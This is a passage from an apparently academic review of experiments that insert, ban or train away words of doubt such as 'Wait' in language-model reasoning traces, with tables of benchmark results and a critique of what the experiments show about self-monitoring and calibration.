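None of these experiments altered expressions of doubt separately from the rest of the reasoning, and most of the texts expressed little doubt. Lanham and colleagues' chains were usually three to six sentences long, and the examples they print go straight to an answer. The maze traces record a search that follows fixed rules, and the written solutions for 3SUM are lists of sums. When corrupting or deleting such text lowers accuracy, the text's role in storing intermediate results is enough to explain the drop, sometimes in combination with cueing.

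## Experiments that insert or remove expressions of doubt

An experimenter can test the effect of written doubt separately from the rest of the reasoning by inserting a word that expresses doubt at a chosen point and letting the model continue. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with the word "Wait" in *s1*, and several later experiments copy their method.

### Forcing a model to continue

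Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes a marker when it finishes reasoning and then gives its answer. In the experiment, whenever the model was about to write this marker, the software added "Wait" instead, and the model had to continue from there.

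In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", skips a letter and gets 2. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gain levelled off at six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself in loops.

AIME 2024, the source of much of the evidence on written doubt, has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the whole gain is two problems. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose AIME results differed by one problem, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points.

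They also varied the inserted text. In each case, they forced the model to continue twice.

| What the software inserted | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the model stopped when it chose | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing, but the model had to continue | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
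| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

In the second row, where the model was forced to continue without an inserted word, it solved 14 fewer problems on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA Diamond than when it chose when to stop. If additional processing were all that mattered, these scores should have risen. With "Wait" inserted, the model recovered all of these losses and solved four more GPQA Diamond questions and one more AIME problem than when it chose when to stop. The inserted word therefore seems to contribute something that forced continuation alone does not.

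It is less clear that the inserted word helps by expressing doubt. The table does not give the length of the continuations, and all three inserted words suggest looking again. An ordinary connective such as "Next" would have been a better comparison than no word, because a model that has written its conclusion and is not allowed to stop has no natural way to continue. The cueing explanation also fits all the results in the table.

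### Word, length and position

Muennighoff and colleagues published a graph in which s1-32B's accuracy rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) attributes most of that rise to the other half of the method, which cuts the reasoning off at a maximum length. Raising the limit improved every model Wu tested this way, including two with no training on long reasoning traces. The lower part of the graph therefore shows that models do badly when they have to answer too early.

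Wu added "Wait" after the complete responses of four other models, twice in succession. The scores are averages over three runs of AIME 2024, except for DeepSeek-V3, which was averaged over two because it produced nonsense in the third.

| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers that the first "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
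| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's output | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter model improved the most, with three more correct answers in 90 attempts. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated its solution, which Wu calls fake reflection. After the second "Wait", 87% of its responses were identical to those after the first.

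The model trained on R1's output already expresses plenty of doubt on its own, and adding the first "Wait" changed only one of its 90 answers. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because a model that monitors itself could already have found every mistake it was able to find, and a model that checks by routine would also have finished its checks by then.

"Wait" can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In a separate run, the 72-billion-parameter model lost a correct answer after the first "Wait", then recovered it after the second and corrected two others. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model changed its answer from wrong to right and back to wrong. The word prompts another attempt without indicating whether the last one was wrong.

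The position of "wait" may matter too. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through a trace and finds that it tends to jump at one point. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while a "wait" after it introduces a check or a restatement. Forced continuation inserts the word where the model would have stopped, which in most traces will be after the jump. This could explain why the insertion changes so little.

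Adding "Wait" has not become more useful with newer models. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tried it on a model that had been through reinforcement learning with a fixed token limit and no longer improved when allowed to write more. The model used more tokens but was no better at turning them into correct answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) includes a version that keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. This controls the length but still doesn't compare "Wait" with a neutral word.

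### Doubt inserted into failed attempts

Kim and colleagues first tried a similar intervention in a version of their paper dated March 2026. They inserted "Wait" just before the final answer of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without reasoning training, and found it ineffective. In their example, the model gets 17 as the answer to a counting problem. The inserted "Wait" is followed by a statement that 17 is not the answer, but the model then repeats the same count and gets 17 again. They conclude that the doubt came too late to influence the solution.

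The revised version inserted cues of doubt into failed attempts, and about 15% of these attempts then reached the right answer. It compared this with plain resampling, in which the model generates text again without a cue. This comparison is essential because a model that solves a problem three times in ten will turn three in ten of its failures into successes by starting again. Only recoveries beyond that rate are evidence that the cue helps.

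The experimenters used the answer key, which a model working alone does not have, to identify failed attempts, and then inserted doubt into those attempts. The recoveries therefore demonstrate what Nelson and Narens call control, but they do not show that the model monitors itself, because the experimenters did the monitoring.

Kim and colleagues can reply that their theory treats doubt and correction as separate, so an experiment on one need not demonstrate the other. The insertion experiment shows that written doubt is useful when it is present. Their evidence that models produce doubt on their own comes from other observations, such as the higher frequency of doubt words on harder tests and in smaller models. We would expect the same observations if models doubted whatever looked difficult.

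Using only failed attempts is also a problem because the cue could not make any of them worse. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and we add the cue to every attempt. Correcting 15% of the 20 failures would gain three answers, but spoiling three of the 80 correct answers, just under 4%, would cancel that gain. Failed attempts are a reasonable place to test the theory, since it concerns solutions that have already gone wrong, but the 15% is not an estimate of how much doubt would help in normal use. Wu, by contrast, added "Wait" to both correct and incorrect attempts and found little net change.

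Kim and colleagues did not compare the cue with a neutral phrase of equal length. Resampling controls for luck, but we still don't know whether "Let me continue" would have rescued as many attempts. Their best answer is that they attach no special importance to particular words, only to the evaluation those words express. But that makes the control more important, because an instruction to evaluate the work again is a useful cue whoever writes it. The closest comparison is the test in which s1-32B had to continue without any inserted word, which has the weaknesses already described.

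They also examined doubt that models expressed without prompting, and put the average precision (the share of doubts that were justified) at 24.4%, so about three in four doubts were unjustified. That is about five times better than doubting steps at random if one step in 20 is wrong, but no better than random if one in four is wrong. Low precision does not rule out a useful signal, because an unjustified doubt does little harm when the check that follows confirms the result.

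Finally, Kim and colleagues count corrections that follow a visible error separately from those that do not. If models monitor themselves, they should make some corrections without a visible error, but routine checks could produce these too. Whether an error is visible also depends on the reader, since "28 days" in a problem about February 2024 is a visible error only to someone who knows that the month had 29.

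### Banning the words of doubt

Removing doubt that a model would have written on its own tests self-monitoring better than inserting doubt does, because the experimenter doesn't decide where the doubt goes. Researchers usually do this by setting the probability of certain words to almost zero while the model writes.

Kim and colleagues ban nine words of doubt in the revised version of their paper. The March version lists 13, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively", "correct" and "check", and reports performance drops of 25% and 19% for the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models trained on R1's output. These drops must be relative rather than in percentage points, since 25% of the larger model's best score of 80.0% is exactly six AIME problems, and 19% of the smaller one's 70.0% is four.

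Both models still solved more than half of the problems. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models expressing doubt in other ways, and give an example in which the larger model writes a formula followed by "Is that correct? Let me check." The example supports their point, but it contains two of the 13 listed words, so the ban was either narrower than the list or ineffective.

Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the probability of eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but". Accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same at all five levels of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) banned 17 words in every spelling and reported that reasoning became more efficient.

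The difference may be due to the tests, since MATH500 is much easier than AIME and doubt is less useful when a model rarely makes mistakes. All these results are hard to interpret because a model may replace "Wait" with another expression of doubt, such as "Is that correct?" A drop in accuracy may therefore understate the value of doubt, and stable accuracy doesn't prove that doubt is useless.

Bans can also remove things other than doubt. The list of 17 words includes "now", "other" and "any", which have many uses in an ordinary calculation. Even "wait" has several uses. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025) found a small set of internal features that make the word more or less likely. The effects of intervening on these features included restarting from the beginning, recalling knowledge, double-checking and expressing uncertainty.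 Kim and colleagues found that doubt words draw more heavily on the problem statement and on earlier doubts, whereas other words draw mainly on the text just before them. A ban may therefore prevent the model from going back to the question, which is useful whether or not the model is unsure.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) switches off internal features that promote hesitation instead of using word lists. The researchers first did this in a model whose reasoning training they had replaced with an approximation made of separable features. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the average response shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy was largely preserved on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original model also shortened its responses but reduced accuracy slightly more.

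The responses shrank by more than half, so the model probably didn't just express the same doubts in other words. Most of the hesitation was apparently unnecessary on most of these tests. But a few doubts could still matter a great deal, because if self-monitoring explains the benefit of reasoning, the ban should mainly hurt attempts that had already gone wrong. Average accuracy can't show whether it does, so an experimenter would need to let the model write until it makes a mistake, and then compare what happens with and without the ban.

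### Training on solutions without doubt

Fine-tuning can stop a model from expressing doubt at all, so it no longer substitutes other expressions of doubt. In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 800 correct traces that contained no doubt. The strongest model, which had 32 billion parameters and had been trained on R1's output, saw its AIME 2024 score fall from 80.0% to 43.3%, or from 24 of 30 problems to 13.

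The March version used two sets of rewritten solutions and reports a larger fall, to 23.3%. Both sets came from LIMO, a collection of 800 problems with long reasoning traces by R1 and similar models, in which "Wait" appears 77 times per response. A strong reasoning model wrote one set by deriving each solution again with the original trace as a guide, and the model to be trained wrote the other in the same way. An automatic grader then removed solutions it marked as faulty. The baseline was training on the original LIMO traces.

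| AIME 2024 score in the March version | Before training | After the strong model's rewriting | After the model's own rewriting | After LIMO, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's output | 80.0% | – | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Several of these differences are tiny. The fall from 13.3% to 6.7% in the first row is two problems, and the fall from 16.7% to 13.3% for Qwen3-14B-Base is one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B contradicts the general pattern, because it did better after training without doubt than after training with it. (Its "own" rewritten solutions came from Qwen2.5-7B, since it wrote poor ones itself.)

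The drop in the strongest model is much larger, but using 80.0% as the baseline may overstate it. Kim and colleagues tried several temperatures, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token, and reported each untrained model's best result. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 50.0%. They scored the LIMO-trained models at temperature 0 but do not state the temperature for the models trained without doubt. If it was also 0, the comparable drop is from 50.0% to 43.3% (two problems) in the revised version and from 50.0% to 23.3% (eight problems) in the March version. Using the temperature 0 baseline would also turn the LIMO result for this model from a small loss into a gain of 23 points.

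*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, provides firmer numbers. The group fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained on R1's output. One version learnt from 800 of the model's own correct responses with the doubt left in, and the other from 800 correct responses that the model had written with the full solution in view. The AIME scores are not multiples of 3.3, so they must be averages over several runs.

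| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Own responses, doubt kept | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The earlier experiment lacked this control. Fine-tuning on 800 traces does little damage in itself, and the loss appears on all four tests, including one with 500 problems, so something in the second set of traces clearly made the model worse.

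That something need not be the lack of doubt, because the responses also differed in length. The first set averaged about 12,000 tokens and the second about 2,000. In a related test on 100 problems, showing the model a full solution cut its responses from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and doubt words from 182.5 to 8.8. Doubt words made up less than 2% of the tokens removed. The rest must include failed approaches, repeated calculations and checks, any of which could have been useful to imitate.

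The same confusion is explicit in the March instructions to the strong model, which require it to avoid expressing uncertainty and also to exclude "any wandering or trial-and-error". The instructions therefore remove exploration on purpose, along with doubt. A person who learned mathematics only from polished proofs would also struggle with an unfamiliar problem, more because the proofs leave out exploration than because they leave out words like "perhaps".

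Kim and colleagues reply that the rewritten solutions preserve the procedure. The instructions ask for all the key equations and the intermediate algebra, so a model that needed only the right steps should have learnt them. They add that training on solutions without expressions of doubt did more harm than banning doubt words, as we would expect if the model could still express doubt in other ways under the ban. The reply is fair for problems whose method is known in advance, but finding the method is a large part of solving a competition problem. Each trial and each check is a sub-task under the decomposition explanation, which therefore also predicts that a model will do worse if its training examples contain only the successful path.

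The follow-up also reports results that weaken the link between doubt and accuracy. Training Qwen3-8B with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used led to shorter responses with fewer doubt words, while accuracy on AIME stayed largely stable. Kim and colleagues infer that the model had been expressing more doubt than it needed. In chemistry, training a model to imitate what it writes when it can see the solution made its responses much shorter and quickly improved its performance. When they applied the same method to mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 performance fell by about 40%. They explain the difference by arguing that a narrow range of familiar tasks leaves little need for doubt, while unfamiliar problems require it.

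Another comparison from the follow-up bears on whether doubt reflects the model's chance of being right. On the same 100 problems, the model scored 30% unaided and 78% when it could see only the short written solution, without the reasoning behind it. The number of doubt words fell only from 182.5 to 159.8. If doubt depended mainly on the risk of error, it should have fallen much further. With the reasoning included, the model scored 98% and used almost no doubt words, but it may simply have followed the confident reasoning it was shown.

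Kim and colleagues also take a more direct approach, penalizing doubt words during reinforcement learning. The model then has no polished solutions to imitate, but the penalty can still discourage restarts and checks that begin with the same words, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of doubt.

### Training on traces full of doubt

If written doubt is valuable, models should improve when they learn to write it, but only some do. After training on LIMO, scores on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 60.0% for Qwen3-14B-Base, from 16.7% to 46.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 13.3% to 36.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved one problem after training, down from two, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solved none before or after. Gemma-3-4b solved one more AIME problem but lost 12 points on MATH500.

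Kim and colleagues attribute the mixed results to what each model could do before training. They measured the probability each untrained model assigned to the words in the LIMO traces. Models that later improved gave "Wait" and "Alternatively" a low but realistic probability, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score fell to zero, almost never produced them. On this view, a model can learn to use doubt from 800 examples only if it already expresses doubt occasionally.

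The explanation is plausible, but a model that assigns a low probability to "Wait" may do the same for the rest of a long, meandering trace, so the doubt words may only be a sign of a wider mismatch. Response length is also a confounder. Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 62.3% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 16,300 tokens after LIMO training, compared with 45.2% and 7,900 tokens after a standard form of reinforcement learning. Training on the LIMO traces increases doubt, the number of steps and exploration together, and the rewritten solutions remove all three together.

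LIMO also influenced which words the models used to express doubt. Among the models trained on R1's output, smaller ones used "perhaps" much more often. The Qwen3 models trained on LIMO, where "perhaps" is rare, used "wait" more often instead. They evidently picked up their words for doubt from the training text, though they still used them more often on harder tests.

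## Whether models express doubt where their errors are

In most experiments on inserted doubt, the experimenters chose where to insert it. A model that monitors itself has to choose where to express doubt, and should do so more often where it has made an error. Researchers have tested this by asking models for their confidence after every step, looking for changes of approach within a reasoning trace, and checking whether reconsidering improves the answer.

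### Finding errors and fixing them

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) summarizes two findings from before reasoning models became common. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and often do worse when asked to look again. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models could not locate their own errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. This suggested that models had more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

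A model may miss an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because nothing prompts it to use that knowledge. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 models without reasoning training the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui put it into the model's own answer, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. The mistakes came from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems and 448 longer solutions. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

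1 − (share corrected in its own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60 of 100 mistakes in the user's message, but only 21 of the same mistakes in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%. The 14 models averaged 64.5%, so they often had the knowledge to correct their own mistakes but didn't use it.

Tsui planted these mistakes, so the blind spot measures only how readily a model questions text presented as its own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. We can't tell whether the models had the knowledge to notice the rest.

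Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median response in four common sets of ordinary training examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced it by 76.0% on mathematical tests. Nearly all of those traces were about other subjects, so the model had evidently learnt a general habit of checking.

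But every item in these tests contained a mistake, so a model that expressed doubt about everything would have scored as well as one that expressed doubt only about the mistakes.

### Stated confidence at the first error

Theron's October 2026 preprint tests both wrong and correct steps from four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). The models solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they had to write their percentage confidence in that step and their percentage confidence that every step so far was correct.

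The models made 15,200 attempts, eight per problem. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that each error was on a problem the model could solve. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first wrong step in each trace, with the reference solution available and the percentages removed. In a trial on 100 faulty solutions, it had identified the exact step in 85. This gave 2,017 traces with an error and 1,821 without.

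In the table, "confidence" is the model's stated confidence that all steps so far are correct.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average confidence in traces without errors | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors where confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
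| Matching correct steps with such a fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of low confidence, all steps | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| AUROC of low confidence, steps with the same number | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong case above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, because the solution was then off track. Wrong steps therefore cluster near the end, and a rule that rates later steps as more likely to be wrong reaches an AUROC of about 0.7. A model whose confidence merely fell as the solution got longer would appear to detect errors. Comparing only steps at the same position in their solutions removes this effect and gives AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561.

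Llama's drops in confidence matched its errors slightly better than chance. When Theron compared errors with correct steps at the same point in the same problem, Llama's confidence fell by 1.23 points more at the errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.94. Difficulty can't explain this, because the problem is the same. But Llama's confidence fell noticeably at only 9% of its errors. If one step in five were wrong, only about 35% of the noticeable falls would occur at a wrong step.

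The percentages also don't combine as probabilities should. If each of six steps is 95% certain, given that the earlier ones are right, the whole solution is about 74% certain, but the models gave nearly the same figure for the whole solution as for the latest step. Theron also tested whether confidence recovers unusually fast after falling at an error, which would hide the error from the model, and found no sign of this in 117 falls, most of them from Llama.

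### How models respond to a low confidence tag

In the second phase, Theron cut failed attempts off just after the first wrong step, changed both of the model's percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let it continue. Theron did the same with correct attempts, cut off at similar points. The figures below are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer.

| | After a wrong step, 95% tag | After a wrong step, 10% tag | After correct steps, 95% tag | After correct steps, 10% tag |
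|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

After a wrong step, the 10% tag raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points over the 95% tag. The tags have the same format, so extra computation can't explain the difference. The meaning of the number matters, as cueing predicts. Kim and colleagues lacked this kind of control when they inserted phrases of doubt into failed attempts. Stating the problem outright worked better still. After "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the number of the wrong step filled in, the models reached the right answer in 13.3% to 43.0% of continuations.

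The models reacted to the doubt about as often when it was unjustified as when it was justified. When Theron also told them to re-examine earlier steps if their confidence was below 50%, the 10% tag made Llama go back over its work in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a correct one. The rates were 46.7% and 42.0% for Qwen, and 83.5% in both cases for Phi-4. If the models could tell which steps were wrong, we would expect them to go back less often when the warning was unjustified. Under this instruction, the tag reduced Llama's success after correct steps from 76.2% to 53.4%.

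These figures determine how accurate a monitor has to be before its warnings do more good than harm. Suppose a share p of the steps it flags are really wrong. Without the additional instruction, a 10% tag gains Llama 10.2 points on those steps and costs 13.0 points on the others. The two effects cancel when

p × 10.2 = (1 − p) × 13.0, so p = 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 0.56

If the monitor flags 100 steps and 56 are wrong, the model gains about 5.7 correct answers from those 56 and loses about 5.7 from the other 44. Gains and losses balance when 36% of flagged steps are wrong for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. Kim and colleagues estimated that 24.4% of spontaneous doubts were justified, but they studied other models, in which an unjustified doubt may do less harm.

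For a developer, Llama's break-even point may be higher than 56%. Llama corrected 13.4% of failed attempts when its own percentages were left in place, so the 10% tag adds only 7.4 points. Theron did not run the equivalent comparison for correct steps.

The preprint has a single author, and only 25 problems were usable for Phi-4. Its main limitation is that it required models to state their confidence as percentages. Little in these models' training would have taught them to write accurate confidence figures after every line, and they might detect an error internally without expressing it as a number. Theron raises this possibility, and also suggests that writing a step may commit the model to it or that the model may be unable to judge the step at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations, and it included no reasoning models.

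### Changes of approach within a trace

A change of approach partway through a trace is a more natural sign of doubt than a percentage. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. At many stages of training, they tested the models on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. GPT-4o labeled a trace as containing a shift only if it had both a cue such as "wait" and a real change of strategy.

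About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 2.6% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without. Most of this difference arises because about 83% of the model's shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem and the temperature, this gap narrowed from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, but the adjusted difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

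They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference rather than self-correction. But self-monitoring could also explain the remaining gap in mathematics. If a model changes its approach because an attempt has gone wrong, attempts with a change will fail more often than others, even if the change improves their chances. To measure the effect of a shift, an experimenter would have to continue the same trace with and without it. A stronger objection to self-monitoring is that shifts occur in only 2.6% of the model's mathematics traces, so they can't account for much of the benefit of reasoning.

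The rate of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 is unclear, because the paper's text gives at most 0.25% and one of its tables gives 4.96%. Both figures are low for a model that writes "wait" so often, so the paper's definition of a shift must exclude most of the model's expressions of doubt.

### Uncertainty and prompted reconsideration

If shifts come from uncertainty, they should be more common in traces with high token entropy, where the model's probabilities for the next word are spread out. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro averaged this entropy over each trace. An increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a shift on crosswords but reduced them by about 40% on mathematics. In the highest-entropy fifth of mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate, but the difference was no longer clear after adjusting for the problem.

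Entropy averaged over a whole trace is weak evidence of how uncertain the model was just before a shift. High entropy at a single word doesn't necessarily indicate an error either. After a correct calculation, "So", "Next" and "Wait" may all be reasonable continuations, and entropy will be high whichever one the model writes.

In the same study, the researchers also asked the model again after its first attempt, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger on high-entropy traces, which suggests that entropy can help determine when software should ask for another attempt. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only half a point.

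On mathematics, the second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about the same share of the right ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Drawing another attempt at random would on average have produced as many losses as gains, so the second attempts were better than the first. The main results don't include a second attempt prompted with a neutral phrase, so we don't know how much the wording contributed.

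### Second thoughts after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces per model on five mathematics tests and used another language model to find every line that gave a possible final answer. They call the text between two such answers a reflection. In the bottle problem, 100,800 would be the first possible answer, and the doubt and the leap-year correction would form a reflection that turns a wrong answer into a right one.

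More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A high rate of confirmation is partly expected, since even a perfect monitor would confirm every correct answer. The rate of correction after a wrong answer is more informative. In models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the next answer after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time, and training on more examples of successful correction did not improve that rate. They also found more reflections on easier problems than on harder ones, whereas we would expect the reverse if the risk of error prompted reflection. Models would produce this pattern if they routinely checked any answer that came early.

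Still, reflection helped somewhat, since average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% when software stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. The method also misses every doubt that comes before the first complete answer, such as a check on the 720 bottles an hour. On hard problems, where the first answer comes late, most useful monitoring might happen before it.

Models may also learn from traces full of doubt for a different reason. Kang and colleagues cut off correct traces after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, and trained two models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show a model several ways of solving a problem.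 This could also explain part of the improvement that Kim and colleagues found after training models on LIMO's doubt-filled traces.

### Confidence in the final answer

The best evidence that reasoning improves a model's self-assessment concerns its confidence in a final answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their counterparts without reasoning training on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated by every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the printed results for two of them, QwQ and the reasoning mode of Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places on every test. This is presumably a copying error, so the count of 33 may be wrong.

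Greater ability does not fully explain the advantage. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered 71.8% of questions correctly, and a version trained on R1's output answered 72.7%. Yet the calibration error, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 12.9 percentage points for the ordinary model and 4.2 for the reasoning model. Reasoning models' calibration also improved steadily as they wrote, while ordinary models' did not.

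A model can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. If it always reports 72% confidence and is right 72% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, and here it rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. In another pair of models it rose more, from 0.675 to 0.777.

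Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the reasoning text and asked the model trained on R1's output for its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning text on TriviaQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
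| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the phrases of doubt, the model became overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model using almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, which happened to divide the answers well. In this test, the phrases of doubt therefore did more to lower confidence overall than to identify wrong answers. Exploring alternatives and going back over earlier ideas did more to separate right answers from wrong ones.

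None of the removals affected accuracy much except removing the reasoning altogether. The alternatives informed the model's confidence but hardly changed its answers, which resembles monitoring without control. That may be because TriviaQA mostly tests recall, and a model that doesn't know a fact can't work it out by doubting its answer.

These results also don't establish private self-knowledge, because they include no comparison with a second model that reads the same trace. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence in answers across different questions, while Theron measured confidence in steps on problems that a model solved only some of the time. A model could do well on Yoon's test by recognizing hard questions and still fail Theron's.

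### Signals that only an observer uses

Predicting errors from a model's internal probabilities works better than asking the model. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked three measures of uncertainty through each trace: token entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the word the model chose, which is highest when p is one half; and an estimate of how much p would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. They applied each measure both to the next word and to the model's eventual answer.

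They summarised each of these six series with five numbers, which were its averages near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. This gave 30 numbers per trace. They then trained a simple statistical classifier on traces marked right or wrong to find which combinations of these numbers indicated an error.

On GSM8K, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and was highest for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.801. On ProntoQA's logic problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.519, close to guessing, to 0.799. Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. However, the paper's discussion links a steeper fall to wrong answers, while its abstract and detailed analysis link it to correct ones.

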